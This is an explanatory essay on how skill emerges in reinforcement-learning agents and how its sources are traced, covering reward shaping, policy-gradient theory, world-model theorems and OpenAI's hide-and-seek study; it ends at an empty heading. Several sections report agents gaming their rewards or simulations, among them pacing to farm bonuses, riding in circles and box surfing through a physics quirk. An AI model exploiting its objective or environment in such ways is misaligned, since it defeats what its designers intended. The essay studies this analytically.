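# How skilled behaviour arises from reward tuning in simulated worlds, and how its source is traced

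## Agents, rewards and the possible sources of their skill

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a world, acts in it and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Much of this work happens in games and other simulated worlds, where an agent can meet the same situation millions of times without damaging anything. Agents trained this way often develop skills that no one programmed. In a hide-and-seek game built at OpenAI, agents rewarded for staying out of sight learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. Researchers in artificial life, who study simulated organisms that copy themselves and evolve, have seen similarly unexpected behaviour, sometimes without any reward.

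An agent's skill never comes from the reward alone, although the reward is the obvious thing to credit because training maximises it. The same reward in a different world, or with a different network, may produce different behaviour or no interesting behaviour at all. Separating these contributions requires a few terms, which can be defined using one small game.

### A corridor with a coin and a chest

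In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine squares, starting on the third from the left. A coin lies on the leftmost square, two steps away, and a chest stands on the rightmost, six steps away. On each turn the agent observes the number of its square and steps left or right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and reaching the chest a reward of 3. Reaching either one ends the game. Every other step gives 0, and there is no time limit.

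The corridor, its contents and the rules of movement make up the world, or environment. The policy is the rule by which the agent turns observations into actions. Here a table with seven rows would be enough, one for each square where the agent still has a choice. In most of the research, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers. The reward belongs to the world, even though it exists for the agent's sake. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, treats it this way because the agent cannot arbitrarily change how its reward is computed.

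Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, $r_2$ is the reward for the one after, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Walking left brings the coin on the second step, for a return of $\gamma$. Walking right brings the chest on the sixth, for a return of $3\gamma^5$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 0.99 and about 2.85, so the best policy walks right. With $\gamma = 0.7$, they are 0.70 and about 0.50, so the best policy walks left. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the agents differ only because of the discount factor, which a spectator can't see on the screen but which might make one agent seem patient and the other greedy.

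By design, the reward does not mention walking right. Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designers want to achieve, not how to achieve it. The agent learns how during training, by trying actions and keeping those that lead to reward. The resulting behaviour can be new to the people who set up the training in the modest sense that they specified only what counts as success.

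### Reproduction in place of reward

Simulated evolution fills in the rest of the table another way, without rewards or any other score. A hundred organisms start in separate copies of the corridor, each with its own seven-row table filled in at random. The chest provides enough food for three offspring and the coin enough for one, and each parent dies after breeding. On average, about 25 organisms will reach the coin and one or two the chest, while the others pace between two squares until they starve. Offspring inherit their parent's table, with an occasional copying error. By the third round of copying, the descendants of even a single chest-goer will probably outnumber those of all the coin-goers.

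The word for what matters here is fitness: whatever decides how many copies an organism leaves. In some experiments the researcher computes it, by measuring how far each creature swims, say, and breeding from the best. That comes close to a reward paid once per lifetime. In others nobody computes anything, and fitness is just what happens to the copies. Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, imagined a very bare version in his book *Vehicles* (1984), which Cosma Shalizi describes in a review: people copy small machines sloppily, and a machine that destroys itself or leaves the laboratory drops out of the copying. (No reward does not mean no designer. Somebody still decided how much food went into the chest.)

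Reinforcement learning changes a single policy in response to the rewards it receives along the way, whereas in the simplest kind of evolution each policy stays fixed for life and only the make-up of the population changes. Fernando and colleagues (2012), who study whether evolution-like processes could run inside a brain, nevertheless describe reinforcement learning as formally in agreement with the dynamics of selection. Roughly, an action that earns more reward than average becomes more probable, much as a type that reproduces more than average becomes more common. They reserve the term "evolutionary units" for things that also multiply, pass on their traits and vary, and they argue that such units search most powerfully where good solutions are sparse. The formal similarity makes it reasonable to ask the same questions about reward-trained agents and evolved organisms, as long as "reward"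 and "fitness" keep their separate meanings.

### Reward tuning

The first reward designers write often fails to produce the behaviour they want. Suppose they want the agent to open the chest. An agent that wanders at random reaches the coin first in three games out of four, so it can learn to go for the coin before the chest has much influence on training. The designers see this and add a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

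With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus makes the best policy walk to the square beside the chest and pace back and forth there for ever, collecting 0.1 on every second step. Its return is about 5.2, compared with about 3.4 for opening the chest. After seeing this behaviour, the designers subtract 0.1 from the reward for every step to the left. Pacing no longer increases the return, so the next training run should produce a policy that ends at the chest.

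In reward tuning, people watch the agent's behaviour, change the reward, and train again until the agent behaves as they want. They may also change the training scenes, such as by starting the agent nearer the chest or removing the coin for the first thousand games. Or they may replace the reward formula with people's judgements of recorded behaviour. Every version of this loop is itself a search in which people do the selecting. A description of the finished agent would list the reward's four numbers (3, 1, 0.1 and −0.1) but would probably not mention that the last one exists only because somebody saw the agent pace.

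### Three questions about one behaviour

The agent now walks past the side of the corridor with the easy coin and straight to the chest. We can ask what in the training produced this behaviour, what inside the agent carries it out, and whether it is treasure-seeking, as it appears to be. People who argue about trained agents often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

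The corridor agent is easy to inspect. Its table has "right" in all seven rows, which fully explains how it chooses its moves but not which of the four rewards mattered. Finding that out requires removing one of the rewards and training again, which researchers call an ablation. Knowing the source of the behaviour is also not enough to describe it correctly. If the chest is moved to the left end after training, the agent will still walk right, to an empty square. It observes only the number of its square, so "seeks the chest" was never a correct description, even though it fitted every game anyone had watched.

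Research on the puzzle Sokoban shows how different these questions can be. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained on Sokoban. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for simulating what its moves would lead to. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that test whether particular information can be read from a network's internal activity, and found what they describe as internal plans. They also used interventions, changing that activity and checking how the agent's behaviour changed. These findings answer the question of what carries the behaviour out.

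Training may have produced a planner because it rewarded solved puzzles, because a wrong push in Sokoban often can't be undone, or because the network passes its information through the same layers repeatedly before each move, which leaves room for planning. Comparing agents can begin to distinguish these explanations, which examining a single trained agent cannot do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* includes some comparisons. It covers networks of other sizes, a network of a different type and a second game, and it records when the plan-like activity appears during training.

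### Six places the skill could come from

The candidates for the source of a skill fall under six heads.

1. The reward or fitness. In the original corridor, a chest worth 1 instead of 3 would have made the coin the better prize.
2. The world, including the other agents in it. A locked door in front of the chest would call for a different skill, and so would a rival walking toward the same chest.
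3. Structure that was there before training began: the agent's body, its senses, its network and the learning algorithm. An agent that could see the chest might learn to go wherever the chest is. One that sees only the number of its square cannot.
4. The designers' adjustments, such as the charge for steps to the left.
5. Earlier training. A language model that enters a simulated world has already met a great deal of text about keys, doors and treasure. Training on other data beforehand is called pretraining.
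6. The observer's interpretation. Some of the skill may exist only in the description.

The sources of an agent's skill act jointly, so their contributions can't be divided into percentages. An agent can't walk to a chest if there is no chest or if it can't step right, so it would make no sense to give each factor half the credit. An experiment can show how changing one ingredient, with the others held fixed, changes the behaviour. Even then, the designers' adjustments are difficult to study, because they act through the reward, the world and the network, and are hard to tell apart from them afterwards.

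The classic argument for crediting an agent's skill to its world comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of a book first published in 1969, he describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant angles up a steep ridge, detours round a pebble and gets home by an irregular path that would be hard to describe geometrically. A friend shown the path without a label might take it for that of a skier on a rocky slope, or of a student searching for a proof. Simon hypothesises that the ant is quite simple and that its path is complex largely because the beach is. He calls this an empirical hypothesis, which can be tested by assuming the ant has a few simple properties and checking whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and similar ones.

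Simon then makes the same claim about human thinking, but he prefers to count a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Almost anything learned then belongs to the environment, which makes it much easier to defend the claim that the person is simple. The same question arises for a trained network, whose adjustable numbers hold what it learned from millions of games. Whether the network is simple depends largely on whether one counts those numbers as part of the agent or part of its environment.

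The beach can also change. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension of the parable by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which we watch many generations of ants after a storm has wiped the sand clean. Later ants behave more efficiently and look smarter because earlier ants have left marks on the beach, though any single ant may be as dumb as before. The same can happen in worlds with many learning agents, or with organisms that alter their surroundings.

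Braitenberg's machines give a reason to suspect that some of an agent's apparent skill is read into its behaviour by the observer. His Vehicle 2 has two sensors and two motors, and the more a sensor detects, the faster its motor runs. Lecture slides from the University of Sussex describe how the wiring affects the vehicle's behaviour. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left motor and the vehicle turns away to the right. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg jokingly calls the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. He calls it love when uncrossed connections slow the motors instead and the vehicle comes to rest facing the lamp.

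In a passage quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), Braitenberg writes that it is easy to build such a machine and watch what it does, but much harder to guess the mechanism from the behaviour. Strictly, it is impossible without opening the machine, because many mechanisms produce identical behaviour. He adds that people who try tend to overestimate the mechanism's complexity. Dawson and colleagues give the example of a Lego version of Vehicle 2 that follows a moving light and traces an intricate line with a pen. Someone who tried to reproduce the line from the drawing alone would write a long program of moves and turns, and would attribute all of that complexity to the robot.

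Trained agents differ from Braitenberg's vehicles in one respect. Braitenberg could say that his vehicles contained nothing "that we have not put there ourselves." The people who train a network cannot say this, because training did the building. They lack the easy understanding that comes from wiring something oneself, so they have to study the finished network much as a biologist studies an animal.

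Such a process can produce what the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, calls "competence without comprehension." His example is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. Natural selection favoured the behaviour for this reason, which the chick does not need to know and which is not represented anywhere. The corridor agent is similar, except that its designers did write the reason down. It appears in the reward, as a 3 beside the word "chest", but not in the seven rows marked "right".

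Dennett doesn't quite use the phrase to dismiss a machine's abilities, as people often do. He thinks that as competence grows, insisting that it involves no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive," and that comprehension probably comes in degrees that everyday language has no words for. He also thinks that romantics credit clever animals with more understanding than they have or need, and that killjoys underrate them in reaction. In his view, researchers discover the actual limits of an animal's competence only gradually, through long series of ingenious experiments.

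## What theory says a reward can and cannot produce

Training uses a short rule to make rewarded actions more likely, and we can draw some conclusions from that rule about where an agent's skill can come from without running experiments.

### One step of training

Shrink the corridor to a single free square, with the coin (worth 1) on its left and the chest (worth 3) on its right. One step ends the game. The policy consists of two adjustable numbers, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_R$, and the agent steps right with probability

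$$\pi(R) = \frac{e^{\theta_R}}{e^{\theta_L} + e^{\theta_R}}$$

and left otherwise. After each game, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly in response to returns, changes both numbers by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $G$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that scales each change. The last factor is the direction to move the numbers to make $a$ more probable. With two actions, the rule multiplies $\alpha G$ by the probability of the action not taken, adds the result to the number for the action taken, and subtracts it from the other number.

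Suppose the agent currently goes left 80% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In one game it happens to go right and gets 3. Then $\theta_R$ rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.24, $\theta_L$ falls by 0.24, and the probability of going right climbs from 20% to about 29%. If it had gone left and got 1, each number would have moved by only 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability of going right would have slipped to about 19%. So taking the coin strengthens the habit of taking the coin, even though the chest is better. The chest wins in the long run because each visit to it moves the numbers so much further. On average, the gap $\theta_R - \theta_L$ grows in one game by

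$$2\alpha \, \pi(L) \, \pi(R) \, (3 - 1) = 0.064$$

Many practical versions first subtract the average return, here 1.4, from $G$, so a coin counts as $-0.4$. The average change is still 0.064, but individual changes vary less by chance.

The reward enters this rule only as a multiplier, and only after the agent has acted. A disappointing coin makes the alternatives more likely, but by amounts that depend on how probable they already were, not on which of them leads to a chest. The average change is proportional to $\pi(L)\,\pi(R)$, so if the agent goes right once in a million games, the change is 160,000 times smaller than before. If the agent never goes right, a chest of any value has no effect.

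Longer corridors make the problem worse. In the original corridor, the random wanderer reached the chest first in one game out of four. If a few early coins teach it to step right only one time in five, it reaches the chest about once in 4,400 games.

Something other than the reward for reaching the chest has to cause the agent's first visit. The cause could be randomness in the agent's choices, a world that sometimes drops the agent near the chest, a rival that pushes the agent to the right, or earlier training that made walking right likely.

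The changes that reward makes to an agent's behaviour accumulate. Once an agent reliably takes the first few steps of a task, its random deviations start from further along, and it tries things that its original policy would almost never have reached. A neural network also uses the same adjustable numbers in different situations, so an action that brought reward in one room may become more likely in rooms the agent has never entered. Training can therefore produce a sequence of a hundred correct moves that an untrained agent would not find by chance in the lifetime of the universe. But this only works if the agent receives some reward along the way, so designers add bonuses.

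### Bonuses that change the best policy, and bonuses that can't

The pacing problem is easy to calculate in a smaller corridor of four squares. The agent starts on square 1, and reaching the goal on square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. The designers add a bonus of 0.5 for every step toward the goal but do not penalise steps away from it.

| What the agent does | Rewards, step by step | Return |
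| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.17 |
| Walks to square 3, then goes back and forth between squares 2 and 3 for ever | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, … | 2.87 |

Going back and forth is the best policy under this reward. A better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, the agent earned a reward while riding toward the goal and lost nothing while riding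 away. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle, so the simulated physics contributed to the behaviour along with the reward. The agent eventually learned the task. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes it reaching a target 1,000 metres away, with separate networks for balancing and steering.

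Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. The designers give every state $s$ of the world a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ they add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designers choose.

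If the potentials in the four-square corridor rise toward the goal, from −1.5 to −1, −0.5 and 0, the three steps toward the goal now bring bonuses of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, and the steps away bring penalties of 0.35 or 0.4. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.5 in bonuses. An agent that goes back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever also collects exactly 1.5. Their totals differ only by the reward for reaching the goal, worth 0.81 after discounting, which only the first agent receives.

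The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a game of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the game goes on for ever, discounting shrinks the first term on the right to nothing. If the game ends, the designers must set the potential to zero wherever it can end. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, and a constant added to every policy's return cannot change which policy is best.

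The condition about endings is easy to miss. The designers of the opening corridor stopped the pacing by penalising a step left as much as they rewarded a step right. But their game can end in two places, and the combined bonus adds about 0.6 to the total reward of an agent that ends at the chest and subtracts about 0.2 from that of one that ends at the coin, so it also made the chest more attractive. The chest was already the better prize in that corridor, but with a smaller chest, the same repair could have unintentionally changed the agent's destination.

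Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy come out best in at least one world. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular world, and designers who know their world well can choose one that is. In the four-square corridor, a bonus of less than about 0.27 per step would have left walking to the goal as the best policy, even with no penalty for stepping back.

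The theorem concerns the best policies, which training may never find. The bonus changes how soon, if at all, the agent comes across good behaviour. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, among agents that learn by estimating the return from each action, one that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates based on the potential. A bonus of this kind therefore amounts to giving the agent better first guesses, and it resembles structure present before training as much as it resembles the reward.

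In the extreme case, the designers know the best return attainable from every square and use those numbers as the potential. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the best attainable return in the modified problem is then zero everywhere. In the four-square corridor the numbers are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so every step toward the goal earns exactly 0, counting the goal's own reward, and every step back earns a negative reward. An agent that considers only its next reward will walk straight to the goal, because the bonus already accounts for the rewards that come later.

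The same mathematics makes it hard to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Infinitely many potentials lead to the same best policies, so even perfect knowledge of its behaviour would not reveal which reward it trained on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result to all changes to the reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

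### The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. On this view, an agent acquires perception, memory, language and social intelligence because it can't get much reward without them, so none of them needs a separate goal.

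"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is, roughly, not being hungry. To keep that reward high, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The paper suggests that the choice of reward may not matter much if the world is rich enough. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a company. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself with a reward only for the result. It picked up openings, tactics and a sense of territory, although nobody rewarded these separately.

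Silver and colleagues also conjecture that, in practice, a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment could develop general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience it would need, and they write that the speed and extent of the process will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the biases built into it.

The proposal and the conjecture need different kinds of support. The squirrel and pebble examples show that maximising a simple reward can require many abilities. This is plausible and relevant to the proposal, but it doesn't show that training would produce those abilities, as the conjecture claims. The policy-gradient rule strengthens company-founding only if the agent has already happened to do something like founding a company, or has taken smaller steps towards it that were rewarded. The conjecture mostly deals with this difficulty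 by assuming a "sufficiently powerful" agent.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number is often the wrong way to express what an agent should do. Suppose a robot should finish its work quickly and avoid hurting anyone. To combine the two aims into one score, its designers must decide in advance how much weight to give each. If they later decide that injuries matter more, an agent that learned only from the combined score must learn again, whereas one that tracked the two aims separately could adjust. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that maximises one number would be dangerous, because it would sacrifice whatever the number left out.

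Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They state that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. That is right if someone can write down the weights beforehand. The disagreement is mostly about how often that is possible and whether it would be wise.

Some goals can't be captured by any weighting. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Suppose we want the corridor agent always to step the same way, but don't care which way. A reward that made "always left" and "always right" equally good would make both steps equally good on every square. An agent that went left on some squares and right on others would then do just as well, even though we wanted to rule that out. Letting the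 reward also depend on the agent's previous step solves the problem. The objection is therefore much stronger against rewards based on too little of what happened than against using a single number as the reward.

A more basic difficulty in explaining where skill comes from is that *Reward is enough* does not specify which reward, in which world, would produce which ability. The proposal also applies to the four-square corridor, where maximising reward produces an agent that can take three steps. If an agent in a much larger world fails to develop language, a defender can say that the world was too poor or the learner too weak. The proposal is therefore hard to test, and someone who accepts all of it could still credit most of an agent's skill to the world.

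### What a competent agent must contain

A different kind of theory concerns what a finished agent must contain, however it learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world, and that an outsider can recover the model by watching what the agent chooses. A world model here is the set of probabilities of each next state, given each current state and action.

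Richens and colleagues assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. Goals can be chains of stages, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and can offer alternatives. For every goal with up to $n$ stages, they assume that the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, so the agent need not be perfect.

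The main idea of the proof is to offer the agent bets about its world. Suppose one square is icy, and a step to the right from it succeeds 70% of the time. The agent must visit the icy square and attempt the step ten times. Its first action commits it to a bet that at most $r$ attempts will succeed or that more than $r$ will, and it achieves its goal if that bet is correct. The better bet depends on $r$. The probability of more than six successes is 65%, so at $r = 6$ a good agent bets on "more". The probability of more than seven is only 38%, so at $r = 7$ it bets on "at most". The point at which it switches reveals, without anyone looking inside the network, that the step works about 70% of the time.

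A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. If it only has to do half as well as the best possible agent, it could switch as early as $r = 6$ or as late as $r = 8$. Longer goals sharpen the estimate again. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate recovered from the agent, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the icy step and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 with goals of 100 stages and about 0.007 with goals of 10,000. The guarantee is weak for rare events, so a very competent agent can still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about something that happens once in a thousand attempts.

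The requirement does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every such goal, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It only has to pick the action most likely to bring about the desired state, which does not require an estimate of how likely that is.

A simplified version of the procedure was also tested on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for the method, but the world was tiny compared with a video game.

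Most agents trained in games fall outside the theorem, because they pursue one goal. The corridor agent's seven rows marked "right" would be the same whether a step to the right worked every time or nine times out of ten, so nobody could recover that probability from them. The older "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often taken to prove that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that, under that theorem, even a policy with the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem requires much more of the agent and establishes a much more substantial model. Probes and interventions are still needed to determine whether a particular single-goal agent, such as the Sokoban player, has learned to plan.

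Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may see only part of the world, and it may choose at random provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof used goals with enormous numbers of them.

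The result for partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent places its bet with the first action and then wanders at random, which is good enough because it has unlimited time. It uses its knowledge of the world only to choose the bet. The goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the probabilities at all, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

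Richens and colleagues prove that the model exists in the policy, in the sense that the agent's choices determine it. They do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. They go further on origins, suggesting that the theorem could remove the need for theories that social life or uncertain food supplies drove the evolution of such abilities, since simple either-or navigation tasks already require a world model. But the theorem covers only agents that already perform those tasks well, and leaves open whether evolution or training on those tasks alone would ever produce one, which is the question those theories address.

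The theorem assumes that an agent is competent, so it cannot show how the agent became competent. The agent might have become so through reward, through selection, or by reading about ice before it entered the world. A programmer could also have measured how often the icy step works and typed in the number.

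## Case reports from hide-and-seek, evolved creatures and a commercial game

Someone has to follow an agent's training to find out how it became competent. Much of what people know about surprising skills in simulated worlds comes from case reports, in which researchers or developers describe what a single system came to do and how they think it got there. One of the most detailed, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), describes a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI in which the agents went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, two more than the researchers had expected.

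### The rules of the game

Two teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with realistic physics. The space contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them long), and a random arrangement of fixed walls and rooms. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see objects and other agents only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and only if nothing blocks the view.

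A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody gets a reward for hiding or seeking. On each step after that, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Any agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

This reward doesn't involve boxes or ramps, but the −10 penalty discourages agents from leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues report that hiders sometimes ran away from it altogether, using boxes as shields.

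The discount factor matters too. A hider that locks a box on the first step gains nothing from it for 96 steps. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.998, so a reward that far away keeps about 83% of its value. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the four-square corridor, it would keep only about 0.004%, and it is hard to see how the agents could have learned to prepare.

The agents trained by self-play, against opponents that were learning at the same time. One network controlled all of them, though each acted on its own observations. Because the two teams' rewards are opposites, the scores don't climb when both teams improve. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked other measures, such as how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked by the end of a game.

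### Six stages

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, forming a closed fort before the seekers were free to move. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. The hiders then took only 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

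The difference between 75 million and 10 million fits the policy-gradient rule, under which reward can strengthen only what an agent already does occasionally. A seeker has to fetch a ramp, place it against the right wall and climb it before it gains any reward. Hiders already spent the preparation time moving and locking boxes, so they had to change their behaviour much less.

Baker and colleagues thought the game would end there, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. The researchers call this box surfing. The hiders then learned that, before building their fort, they should lock every box they weren't using.

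Surfing is possible because an agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent that holds the box beneath it takes the box along. A real person standing on a crate can't move it across a warehouse by gripping it and leaning forward, because there is nothing outside the crate to push against. The people who wrote this rule of the simulated physics had not noticed that it allowed surfing, and OpenAI said in its announcement of the study that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Of the six possible sources of skill, the world clearly contributed to surfing, which would have been impossible if agents could push only while standing on the floor.

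### What the researchers varied

Batch size, the amount of recent play that training averages over before each change to the network, had the largest effect of any training setting. With the standard batch of 64,000 pieces of play, each ten steps long, the agents reached the fourth stage after 132 million games, or 34 hours. (The running count in the account of the stages is nearer 110 million.) With batches of 32,000, they needed only slightly more games, although training took longer. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, according to Baker and colleagues, training never converged. OpenAI's announcement has the weaker claim that these runs never reached the fourth stage in the number of games allotted to them, which leaves open whether they would have reached it later.

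Training also used a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate serves the same purpose as the average return in the one-step corridor. The critic received information about the whole game, including whatever was behind walls. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent itself could observe, training with the same amount of compute never got past the third stage. The finished agents play without the critic, so watching them would not reveal that it had mattered.

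Baker and colleagues report that some apparently small rules, such as the minimum number of long boxes and whether locks belong to a team or to an individual agent, greatly changed how much play the agents needed. Giving every agent its own network still led to all six stages, but more slowly.

They also made the world less random, one step at a time:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
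| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that fewer stages emerge as randomness decreases, but in the table the number of stages fell only in versions without walls. As long as there were walls, fixing the team size and the boxes did not reduce the number. Removing the walls reduces randomness, but it also gives hiders more to build. A hider in a room with one doorway can shut itself in with one box, whereas a hider on an open floor has to enclose itself completely. In two of the four versions without walls, the hiders just ran away and used boxes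 as movable shields. The version without walls that did reach four stages had teams of up to three, as one would expect if hiders were limited by building material and labour.

A fairer test of randomness would keep the walls but fix their positions. The closest example is the quadrant environment, a simpler world with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp. Its interior walls never move, although the doors do. Agents there still went through four stages. They couldn't lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders pulled it into the room before blocking the doors.

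### "Solely a result of the autocurriculum"

Baker and colleagues write that the strategies are "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition." An autocurriculum is a series of tasks that agents set one another by improving. Once hiders build forts, for example, seekers must learn to get inside.

The sentence follows a remark that the agents had no direct incentive to touch objects or explore. It is correct if it means only that the agents received no reward for building, but the study's other results contradict the claim that competition was enough on its own. The later strategies did not appear in the runs with small batches, in the runs with a restricted critic or on the open floor, even though the same teams competed for the same reward. OpenAI's announcement has a version that is easier to defend, which omits "solely" and credits the autocurriculum together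 with "the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek."

There are still good reasons to think competition was necessary. Locking a ramp helps a hider only if a seeker would otherwise have used it, so the fourth stage depends on the third. The researchers also trained agents without competition and rewarded them for novelty, giving them $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ for reaching a situation they had already met $N$ times. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also covered rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The announcement describes their handling of objects as seemingly undirected, with nothing like shelter construction.

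However, this comparison changed the reward as well as removing the opponents. A cleaner experiment would keep the game the same, freeze the seekers before they learn to use ramps, and continue training the hiders. If competition works as Baker and colleagues suppose, the hiders should keep building forts and ignore the ramps, however long training continues.

The study's food protection game shows how much the other rules matter even when competition is fierce. Seekers received a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a big fort around the food. But the rules only stopped seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase, and other agents could still move them. After about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders learned to use this phase to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in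 with long boxes.

The hiders in this game were also penalised for being close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, they learned the trick in half the time, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout, they took twice as long, kept to the middle of the floor and pushed the seekers along with a long box. The hiders found the trap every time, but the penalty affected how they built it and how long they took to find it.

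### Testing the fort builders on other tasks

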